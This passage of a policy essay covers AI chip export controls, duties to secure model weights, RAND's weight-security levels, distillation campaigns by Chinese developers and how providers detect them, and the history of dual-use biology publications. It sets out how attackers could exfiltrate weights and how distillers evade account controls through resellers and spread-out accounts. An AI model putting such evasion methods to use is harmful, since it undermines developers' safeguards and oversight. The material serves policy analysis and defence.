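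BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, or at 1,600 for chips with enough performance per unit of area.

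The 2022 export controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed and sold the resulting H800 in China, where DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model behind R1. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap after DeepSeek already had its chips.

### Open weights and the rule of January 2025

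In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, but not to restrict them yet. According to *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's report, restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and might slow rival states. They would also hinder outside safety research, and would leave the risk in place if other countries kept releasing similar models. Some commenters also argued that the reasoning in Bernstein's case would protect the publication of weights, although the law professor Alan Rozenshtein disputes this.

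The objection about other countries now looks the strongest. The AI Security Institute found the two open-weight models only months behind on cyber tasks, and both were Chinese, so an American ban on publication would not have made them unavailable. The US government has largely followed the advice. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and American officials have tested several Chinese ones.

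Closed models came under export control first. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. The rule, published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Developers could have sent the weights fairly freely to companies from 18 allied countries, but BIS would normally have refused applications to send them to anyone else. Gibson Dunn notes that BIS regarded computation as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do.

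Published weights were exempt, but two law firms gave different reasons. ArentFox Schiff cited the general exemption for published technology, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) cited the smaller size of open-weight models. The difference is important because the general exemption would still apply if the world's most powerful model were open-weight.

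Published models also affected the threshold for closed ones. If C is the number of operations used to train the most advanced published model, a closed model needed a licence only if its own training reached

max(10²⁶, C)

If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, developers could have exported any closed model trained with less computation. This makes some sense, because guarding a model achieves little when an adequate substitute is on the internet. But any developer, including a Chinese one, could have loosened the American rule by publishing a bigger model.

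On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal probably makes little difference to theft, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement.

### Renting chips abroad

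BIS used the same interim rule to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips in other countries. Companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent time on them abroad, which had undermined the chip controls for years. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

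A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Knowledge legally includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre doesn't say enough about its customers, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

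The threshold is low by the standards of leading AI developers. Running at 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 760 H100s would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Since BIS counts the computing at one data centre or a linked group, a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing from several unconnected operators. Those chips would be enough to run many copies of a finished model, but the company could not easily combine them for one large training run.

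The rule's legal basis is not entirely certain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would have extended its powers to cover it (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS now says that a rule of October 2023 had already banned the practice. If a data-centre operator sues, the government will have to explain why it supported the bill if it already had that power.

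### Selling chips to China

The government also approved direct sales in 2026. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. A month later BIS began reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming they would be denied. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, and laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

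By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures come from a congressional report covered in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Three unnamed people told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed staff to process H200 applications faster. The number of chips approved is more than a thousand times the number of H100s that now requires a licence to rent, so it is hard to see how both policies reflect the same judgement about risk.

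Far fewer chips seem to have reached mainland China. Beijing restricts H200 imports to encourage its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to a Reuters report cited by Financial Express. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, it had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them and related products in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* adds that the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips there.

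As of late 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully obtain H200s if BIS approved the sale, Beijing allowed the import and Nvidia resumed shipping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions were needed.

### Duties to secure model weights

Export licences govern transfers that a developer intends to make, so preventing theft takes a different law, one that requires the developer to guard its weights. The January 2025 rule came close to doing this. Gibson Dunn explains that it would have let companies from the United States and allied countries send weights to many destinations without a licence, but only for storage in facilities that met set security standards. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that BIS deleted that exception when it removed most of the rule in November 2026. Nothing comparable appears to have replaced it in federal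 law. Trade-secret law, under which prosecutors charged Williams, gives developers an indirect incentive to guard their weights, because it protects only owners who take reasonable measures to keep their information secret.

The clearest duty is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. "Adequate" is vague, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail, but the code waives the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are available to download. Its drafters, like BIS in 2025, saw no point in protecting a model that has a free substitute.

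California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. The law sets no minimum standard for that security. Developers must report stolen weights to the state as a safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the state might never learn of a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. New York has passed a similar law.

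### Is computing power the right thing to control?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that officials have come to treat computing power as the danger itself, when it is only a rough sign of it. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train systems that identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss both the Ukrainian models and the systems trained on Zhousidun.

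Gupta and Reddie also argue that because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, it could loosen its rules without showing that the danger had fallen. It did so when it abandoned the 2025 framework and approved H200 sales. Gupta and Reddie would instead judge an AI system by what it can do and what its users intend, with regularly updated tests of dangerous abilities.

The case for controlling chips is mainly practical. AI also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those. Chips are physical goods, very few factories can make the best ones, and customs officers can stop shipments. Gupta and Reddie accept that chips are easy to count but deny that this makes them a good measure of danger.

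Computing thresholds miss small military models, and it is hard to see what would catch them. A model with 10 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes, which is small enough to email. A government could classify it as a weapon and still be unable to stop people copying it. Testing a model requires access to it, which a rival state will not give, and happens after training, when the weights can already be stolen. Controls on chips can take effect before a model is trained.

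How much the chip controls have slowed China is uncertain. After nearly four years of them, the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind on cyber tasks. But Chinese companies could rent restricted chips for most of that time, so the controls' apparent failure is weak evidence of what tighter ones would achieve.

The amount of computing power used to train a model is most useful as a first filter for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk too if it is just as capable.

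## Securing AI models against theft and copying

The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable AI models, but which defences are adequate depends on who is trying to steal the models. Defences that stop a lone hacker may barely slow an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a scale that matches protective measures to classes of attacker. Even strong protection for the weights does not prevent distillation, because a rival can collect a model's answers through ordinary accounts and train its own model on them.

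### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI developers and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the protection needed against one class of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it.

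| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Regular software updates, two-step logins, access records |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Few copies of the weights, software that lets staff use but not copy them, checks for insider threats |
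| SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with the best state resources | Storage cut off from all other networks, supervised access for everyone |

Each of these budgets covers one operation. RAND warns that they can understate the threat from states, which reuse tools they have already paid for. It estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year. RAND also defines the top level cautiously, as one at which a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

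SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Peter Williams, who carried exploits out of Trenchant on a portable drive, would count as an SL3 attacker even though no criminal organisation backed him.

The higher levels also require more independent layers of protection, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30% chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, and they would be far less so if one administrator could switch off several of them. This is one reason the higher levels require so much checking of staff.

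### How far developers have got

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the highest level on its security scale, impossible to reach. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scale to the research ideas behind AI models. They thought that most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels, that ordinary companies could probably reach the third level, and that the top two might again require government help. These are guesses about the industry as a whole and do not show that any particular company has reached a given level.

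Developers have set targets below SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to protect the weights from most non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so it aimed lower than SL4. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale, depending on what a model could do.

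A company's stated security target is weaker evidence that its models are protected from theft than a test of its defences would be. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but they could let skilled outsiders try to break in and publish whether the attempts succeeded.

### Can anyone stop a state?

RAND concluded that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought Security Level 3 (SL3) would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and the NSA's loss of its own exploits lend some support to the second view.

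Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, is more hopeful in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He accepts that companies cannot protect all their secrets from a state, but argues that model weights are easier to defend than most secrets because the files are huge and almost nobody who uses a model needs a copy of them.

The size of the files matters because it takes time to move them. If S is the size of the weights and r is the fastest rate at which data can leave the building, stealing them takes at least

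t = S / r

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in about 27 minutes. If special hardware limited outgoing data to ten gigabytes a day, the theft would take 200 days, giving the developer far longer to notice.

A limit on the data leaving a data centre has to be high enough to let the model's answers out. Suppose a data centre generates 100 billion tokens a day. At about four characters of text per token, that is some 400 gigabytes. A limit that high would also let two terabytes of weights out in five days, or sooner if a thief compressed the files. Limits on outgoing data are therefore most useful for an unreleased model with few users. For a popular model, the hardware also has to check that the outgoing data consists of answers. Brundage proposes a similar check, which would allow only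 approved kinds of data through the cables. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate use.

Brundage also compares weights to the private keys behind secure websites, which companies routinely protect even though billions of people depend on them. The analogy is encouraging but imperfect, because a key is tiny and can stay inside a sealed device that performs one simple calculation, while a large model has to run across many chips. RAND recommended developing similar sealed devices for AI. Its experts also strongly favoured confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a chip processes it. In 2024, RAND judged that this technology was not ready for large models in daily use, and Brundage later said much the same.

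Attackers can misuse even well-protected keys. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates without needing to take the keys. Likewise, attackers who can operate a protected AI model may gain much of what they would get by stealing its weights.

Brundage makes a good case for trying to protect model weights, but he doesn't show that a state would fail to steal them. He hopes to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. That is hard when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the most capable attackers RAND considers can spend up to a billion. It may still be achievable for a few models kept under unusually strict conditions, which are the ones Brundage most wants to protect.

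### What security costs

Tighter security slows down the people who build the models. If fewer employees can use the weights directly, fewer can contribute to some projects. If teams cannot discuss their work with one another, researchers may miss errors or repeat each other's experiments. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

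A rough calculation shows why a company might hesitate to adopt security measures that slow its research. Suppose it leads a rival by four months, and the measures would slow its research by 20%, or 2.4 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the measures are worthwhile only if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by at least 60 percentage points. Measures that slow research by 5% need to reduce it by only 15 points.

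These numbers are invented, and they cover only the company's lead, not the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else. A company acting in its own interest will tend to ignore that harm and spend too little on security. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund shared tools, which would reduce the cost for each developer. A common security requirement would also keep any one company from falling behind its domestic competitors by spending more on security, though foreign rivals could still gain.

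Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. A better training method may fit into a few sentences, so an employee can give it away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method may improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model. The thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method.

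Their main remedy is to divide information so that few people know all of an important idea. At the higher levels, this could mean isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such rules might drive away the people who produce the ideas. Brundage adds that requiring security clearances for everyone at leading American developers is impractical because so many essential staff are not citizens.

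A developer can choose different security levels for different secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of protecting weights at the fourth level and research ideas at only the second. This seems a sensible compromise for most developers, although it means a well-equipped rival will learn some of their methods.

### The known record of theft

RAND counted one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online while Meta was distributing them to approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders, so better security at its own data centre might not have prevented the leak.

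On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for details of every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their companies' model weights, and of the measures used to prevent it. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters report by Alper, noted that few cases of stolen weights had become public. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

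Khanna warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead at the click of a button. The public record doesn't show whether such a theft has already happened. Several security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. If outsiders learned of only one theft in five, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The developer would also see few signs of a theft if the thief ran the stolen model in private.

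The record may also be short because a rival that can get useful training data through ordinary accounts has less to gain from a difficult theft. This practice, called distillation, is a partial substitute for stealing the weights, so it lowers V, the value of the stolen weights in the thief's test.

### Copying through ordinary accounts

Developers often distil their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions, and some allow customers to do it too. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, describes four ways in which a rival can use a stronger model without permission:

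- It can generate new training examples, such as programming tasks with solutions.
- It can try to obtain the model's step-by-step reasoning, which many American developers hide for this reason.
- It can have the model remove errors and duplicates from existing training data.
- It can have the model grade the answers of the model in training, which then learns from the grades.

Each request can look harmless. A student might ask for help with one programming problem, and a company might ask the model to check a thousand answers from its own software. The activity is distillation only if someone later uses the model's answers to train another model, and the provider cannot see that use.

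Many of the requests also travel through what CNAS calls "transfer stations", black-market resellers that serve China. These resellers carry translation and ordinary programming work too, so the provider sees distillation requests mixed with other traffic. One reseller lists banned accounts as a normal business expense.

In February 2026, Lawfare reported, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, or eleven a day if spread over two months, which is fewer than many programmers make. Anthropic has since alleged a larger campaign of 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts, or about 1,150 per account. These are the company's own figures. The averages also don't show how active the busiest accounts were, and those accounts would be easier to spot.

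The companies behind the campaigns adapt quickly. CNAS reports that Anthropic released a new model during a campaign it attributed to MiniMax, a Chinese developer, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The official response

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the office's director, Michael Kratsios, said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. ASIS International reported that the administration planned to share information with developers and help them coordinate. Lawfare was unimpressed by these plans and by a vague promise to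 "explore" ways of holding the foreign companies accountable.

The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation. CNAS pointed out that, under existing law, the Commerce Department did not treat access to a hosted model as a controlled export. Even if the department put a reseller on its trade blacklist, American developers might still be free to answer the reseller's requests. CNAS wanted the president to use emergency powers to bar developers from providing such services to named companies.

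In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the "critical core" of their model development.

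The agencies' involvement makes the general accusation more credible, since developers have a commercial interest in accusing competitors of copying. But some details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 first appeared in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek later released updated models under similar names, which may explain part of the list, but both American models still came out after the stated period.

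The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China reported that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models.

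### What account controls can detect

CNAS sorts the evidence available to a provider into four kinds. Resellers can hide most of it, and using any of it places some burden on honest customers.

| Evidence | What may look suspicious | How resellers obscure it | Possible cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | False details, shared payment methods | Using accounts bought from others | Handing over documents, or failing to qualify |
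| Network | Connections from excluded countries | Routing requests through other places | Blocked travellers and users of privacy services |
| Behaviour | Use day and night, new accounts at maximum use | Spreading work across accounts and mixing it with ordinary requests | Limits on heavy but legitimate use |
| Prompts | Bulk requests for reasoning or training examples | Rewording requests, though the provider still receives them | Closer inspection of confidential work |

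Rate limits make distillation more expensive but rarely stop it. If a campaign needs Q queries in T days and each account can make r a day, the number of accounts it needs is

N = Q / (rT)

Collecting 16 million answers in 60 days takes about 2,700 accounts if each is limited to 100 queries a day, or 13,300 if the limit is 20. If each account cost $50, the stricter limit would make the collection roughly $530,000 more expensive. A large developer could easily afford that, while an honest programmer might reach the limit in a morning. The limit would do much more to stop an opportunistic adversary with a single account.

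Looking for patterns across accounts is more promising, because thousands of accounts controlled by one company may start, stop and change models together. But a large campaign can spread its requests across several developers and cloud companies, so each sees only part of it. Amazon's cloud service promises customers not to share their requests with the developers of the models they use, and American companies worry that exchanging customer information could breach competition or privacy law. CNAS suggests a shared database of coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, which would let companies find matches without revealing the text.

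Even accurate detection would flag many honest users. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, and its detection system flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 20,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones. The provider could ask flagged users for more identification, but closing all their accounts would be a serious mistake.

The agencies propose a less visible response, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Providers could give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or switch them to a weaker model without telling them, and in confirmed cases could secretly alter the answers. These measures would make the collected data less useful, but secretly worsening the service is hard to justify for accounts that are only under suspicion. In the example above,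 five out of six flagged customers would be honest, and a hospital or security team among them would not know it was getting worse help. The agencies also say that Chinese companies already check answers for signs of such countermeasures.

### How much of a capability distillation transfers

Results from controlled distillation experiments vary widely with the task and the training data. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a small Alibaba model on 800,000 examples produced with R1. The small model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored 47%. Distillation closed more than three-quarters of the gap between that score and R1's. But this was a favourable case, because mathematical answers are easy to check and DeepSeek, as R1's owner, had the model's full reasoning.

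In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues had found much smaller gains from distillation. They trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The results at first impressed human judges, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the training examples covered poorly, they remained almost as far behind ChatGPT as before. This suggests that distillation is much better at improving particular skills than at making up for a weak underlying model. Brundage similarly expects that a rival will sometimes still want the actual weights.

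The volume of data in the recent campaigns is substantial. CNAS cites an estimate that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the 6.4 billion that may have been used in one stage of R1's training. A third of that total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 figure, not larger "by orders of magnitude" as CNAS concludes. Assuming an equal split is also misleading, because Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. At the same average length, those would contain less than 4 billion tokens.

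CNAS also argues that competitive companies would not put so much effort into distillation if it did not work. This is reasonable, but the benefit could still be small. At $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, which a company spending hundreds of millions on a model might pay for a modest improvement. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this. The strengths of Chinese models don't settle the question either. They do relatively well at programming and science, perhaps because these skills are easier to distil, or perhaps because developers concentrated on them for their commercial value.

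The same uncertainty applies to hacking ability. A letter quoted by Lawfare warned that distillation would help Chinese companies reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Help Net Security names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as models that Z.AI had distilled by then. If those were its main sources, Z.AI came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability by combining its own work with answers from less restricted models, and tighter control of Mythos Preview's accounts would not have prevented that.

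## Biological knowledge, materials and design tools

Once a biology paper is published, anyone can copy it and nobody can take it back. Pathogens are harder to acquire, because someone has to keep them alive, ship them or build them from ordered DNA, and an employer or supplier has a chance to refuse at each step. AI tools that design proteins and genomes are files, so they can spread as fast as papers, but turning a design into anything physical still takes a laboratory.

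### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both. The World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed nearly 600 human cases of H5N1 since 2003. About 60% of those patients had died, but the virus rarely passed between people.

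That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials who knew which mutations mattered could watch for them in poultry, and vaccine makers could prepare. Critics replied that few countries analysed bird viruses fast enough to use such a warning, and that the same details could help someone start a pandemic.

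The board wanted to give the missing details to researchers and officials who needed them, but no system for doing so existed, and American officials found that export and freedom-of-information laws would make one hard to set up. That left a choice between publishing everything and publishing very little. On 30 March 2012, after the authors had revised and clarified their papers, the board reversed itself and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to six for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

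The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper can count as an export.

American health officials have since used the mutations to help judge how dangerous new bird flu strains are, and there is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers. This doesn't prove either side right, because the benefit was modest and a catastrophe that was unlikely in any given year could easily not have happened since 2012.

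### Horsepox

The next major dispute was over the synthesis of horsepox, a virus that is not known to cause serious illness in people. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt it from DNA ordered commercially. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, funded the work because it hoped to make a smallpox vaccine from the virus.

Horsepox is a close relative of smallpox. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, officially keep the virus. Critics feared that a published account of how to build horsepox would help someone build smallpox, which would make guarding the stocks at those two laboratories much less useful.

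Evans answered that the result should have surprised no one, since other scientists had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. He also argued that a public demonstration would push governments to prepare. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, thought the benefits were too small to justify the risk, partly because newer and safer smallpox vaccines already existed. Evans's point about poliovirus also weakens his own case, because if experts already knew the work was possible, governments learned little from the demonstration and the paper mainly added practical detail.

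Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its dual-use research committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### The unilateralist's curse

In a 2018 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gregory Lewis asked whether the horsepox paper was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had coined the term for situations in which several people can each act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them. The curse can lead to harmful publications even if everybody means well and nobody is unusually careless.

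Suppose that publishing a certain result would do 10 units of net harm. Five laboratories could each publish it. Each estimates the value with a random error whose standard deviation is also 10, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single laboratory then has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%

With ten laboratories, it is 82%. If the five voted instead and followed the majority, the chance of publication would fall to about 3%.

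A laboratory that cannot arrange a vote can instead require a larger estimated benefit before it publishes. In this example, if each of the five published only when it estimated the benefit at more than about 8 units, rather than more than zero, the chance of a harmful publication would fall back to 16%, the same as with one laboratory.

Giving every laboratory a veto would cause the opposite error. If the result had a benefit of 10 units and any one of the five laboratories could block it, the one with the most pessimistic estimate would decide, and the group would suppress a useful finding 58% of the time. The argument therefore supports joint decisions more than secrecy.

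A vote also works well only if the voters' errors are independent. Virologists read the same papers and earn credit for publishing, so many of them may lean the same way. Journals create the same problem again, because researchers can keep submitting a paper until one accepts it, as Evans's team did. Scientists can still agree among themselves to hold back. A group that included researchers in the field did so in 2024, when it called for nobody to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

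### The anthrax letters

Physical material is easier to control than a paper, but its owners have to trust the people who work with it. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Another 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

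The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million from the government. The FBI then concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, the former Camp Detrick. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The FBI had matched rare genetic variants in the spores to a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the match supported a link to the flask but did not prove one. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the statistical basis of the genetic tests. Prosecutors also had evidence about Ivins's behaviour and late hours in the laboratory, but they said more than a hundred people had had access to the flask. Some of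 his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder without anyone noticing.

These doubts concern who sent the letters more than where the anthrax came from. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which more than a dozen laboratories held, largely for defensive research. Even if the FBI named the wrong person, the attacker probably got the anthrax, directly or indirectly, from a laboratory that was studying how to protect people from it.

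Attribution has improved since then but is still unreliable, according to a Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The commission thinks AI could help investigators, but could also help attackers design agents that existing methods cannot trace. RAND advises deterring well-funded attackers by threatening consequences, but a government can only carry out that threat if it can identify the attacker.

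### More laboratories, more insiders

The United States responded to the letters by spending far more on biological defence. GAO found that the number of high-containment laboratories registered to work with closely regulated pathogens rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It also found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had in total. In late 2008 a commission set up by Congress reported that nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle these pathogens.

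Suppose that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out an attack. With 5,000 people, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 5%. With 15,000, it is 14%. But the extra research may also produce vaccines, drugs and tests that make any attack less harmful, whoever carries it out. If I is the expected harm from insiders, O is the expected harm from everyone else, k is the factor by which the number of insiders grows, and d is the share of harm that the research prevents, the expansion reduces the total when

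(1 − d)(kI + O) < I + O

If the number of insiders triples and they were responsible for half the original risk, the research has to prevent more than half of the harm. If they were responsible for a tenth, it has to prevent only about 17%.

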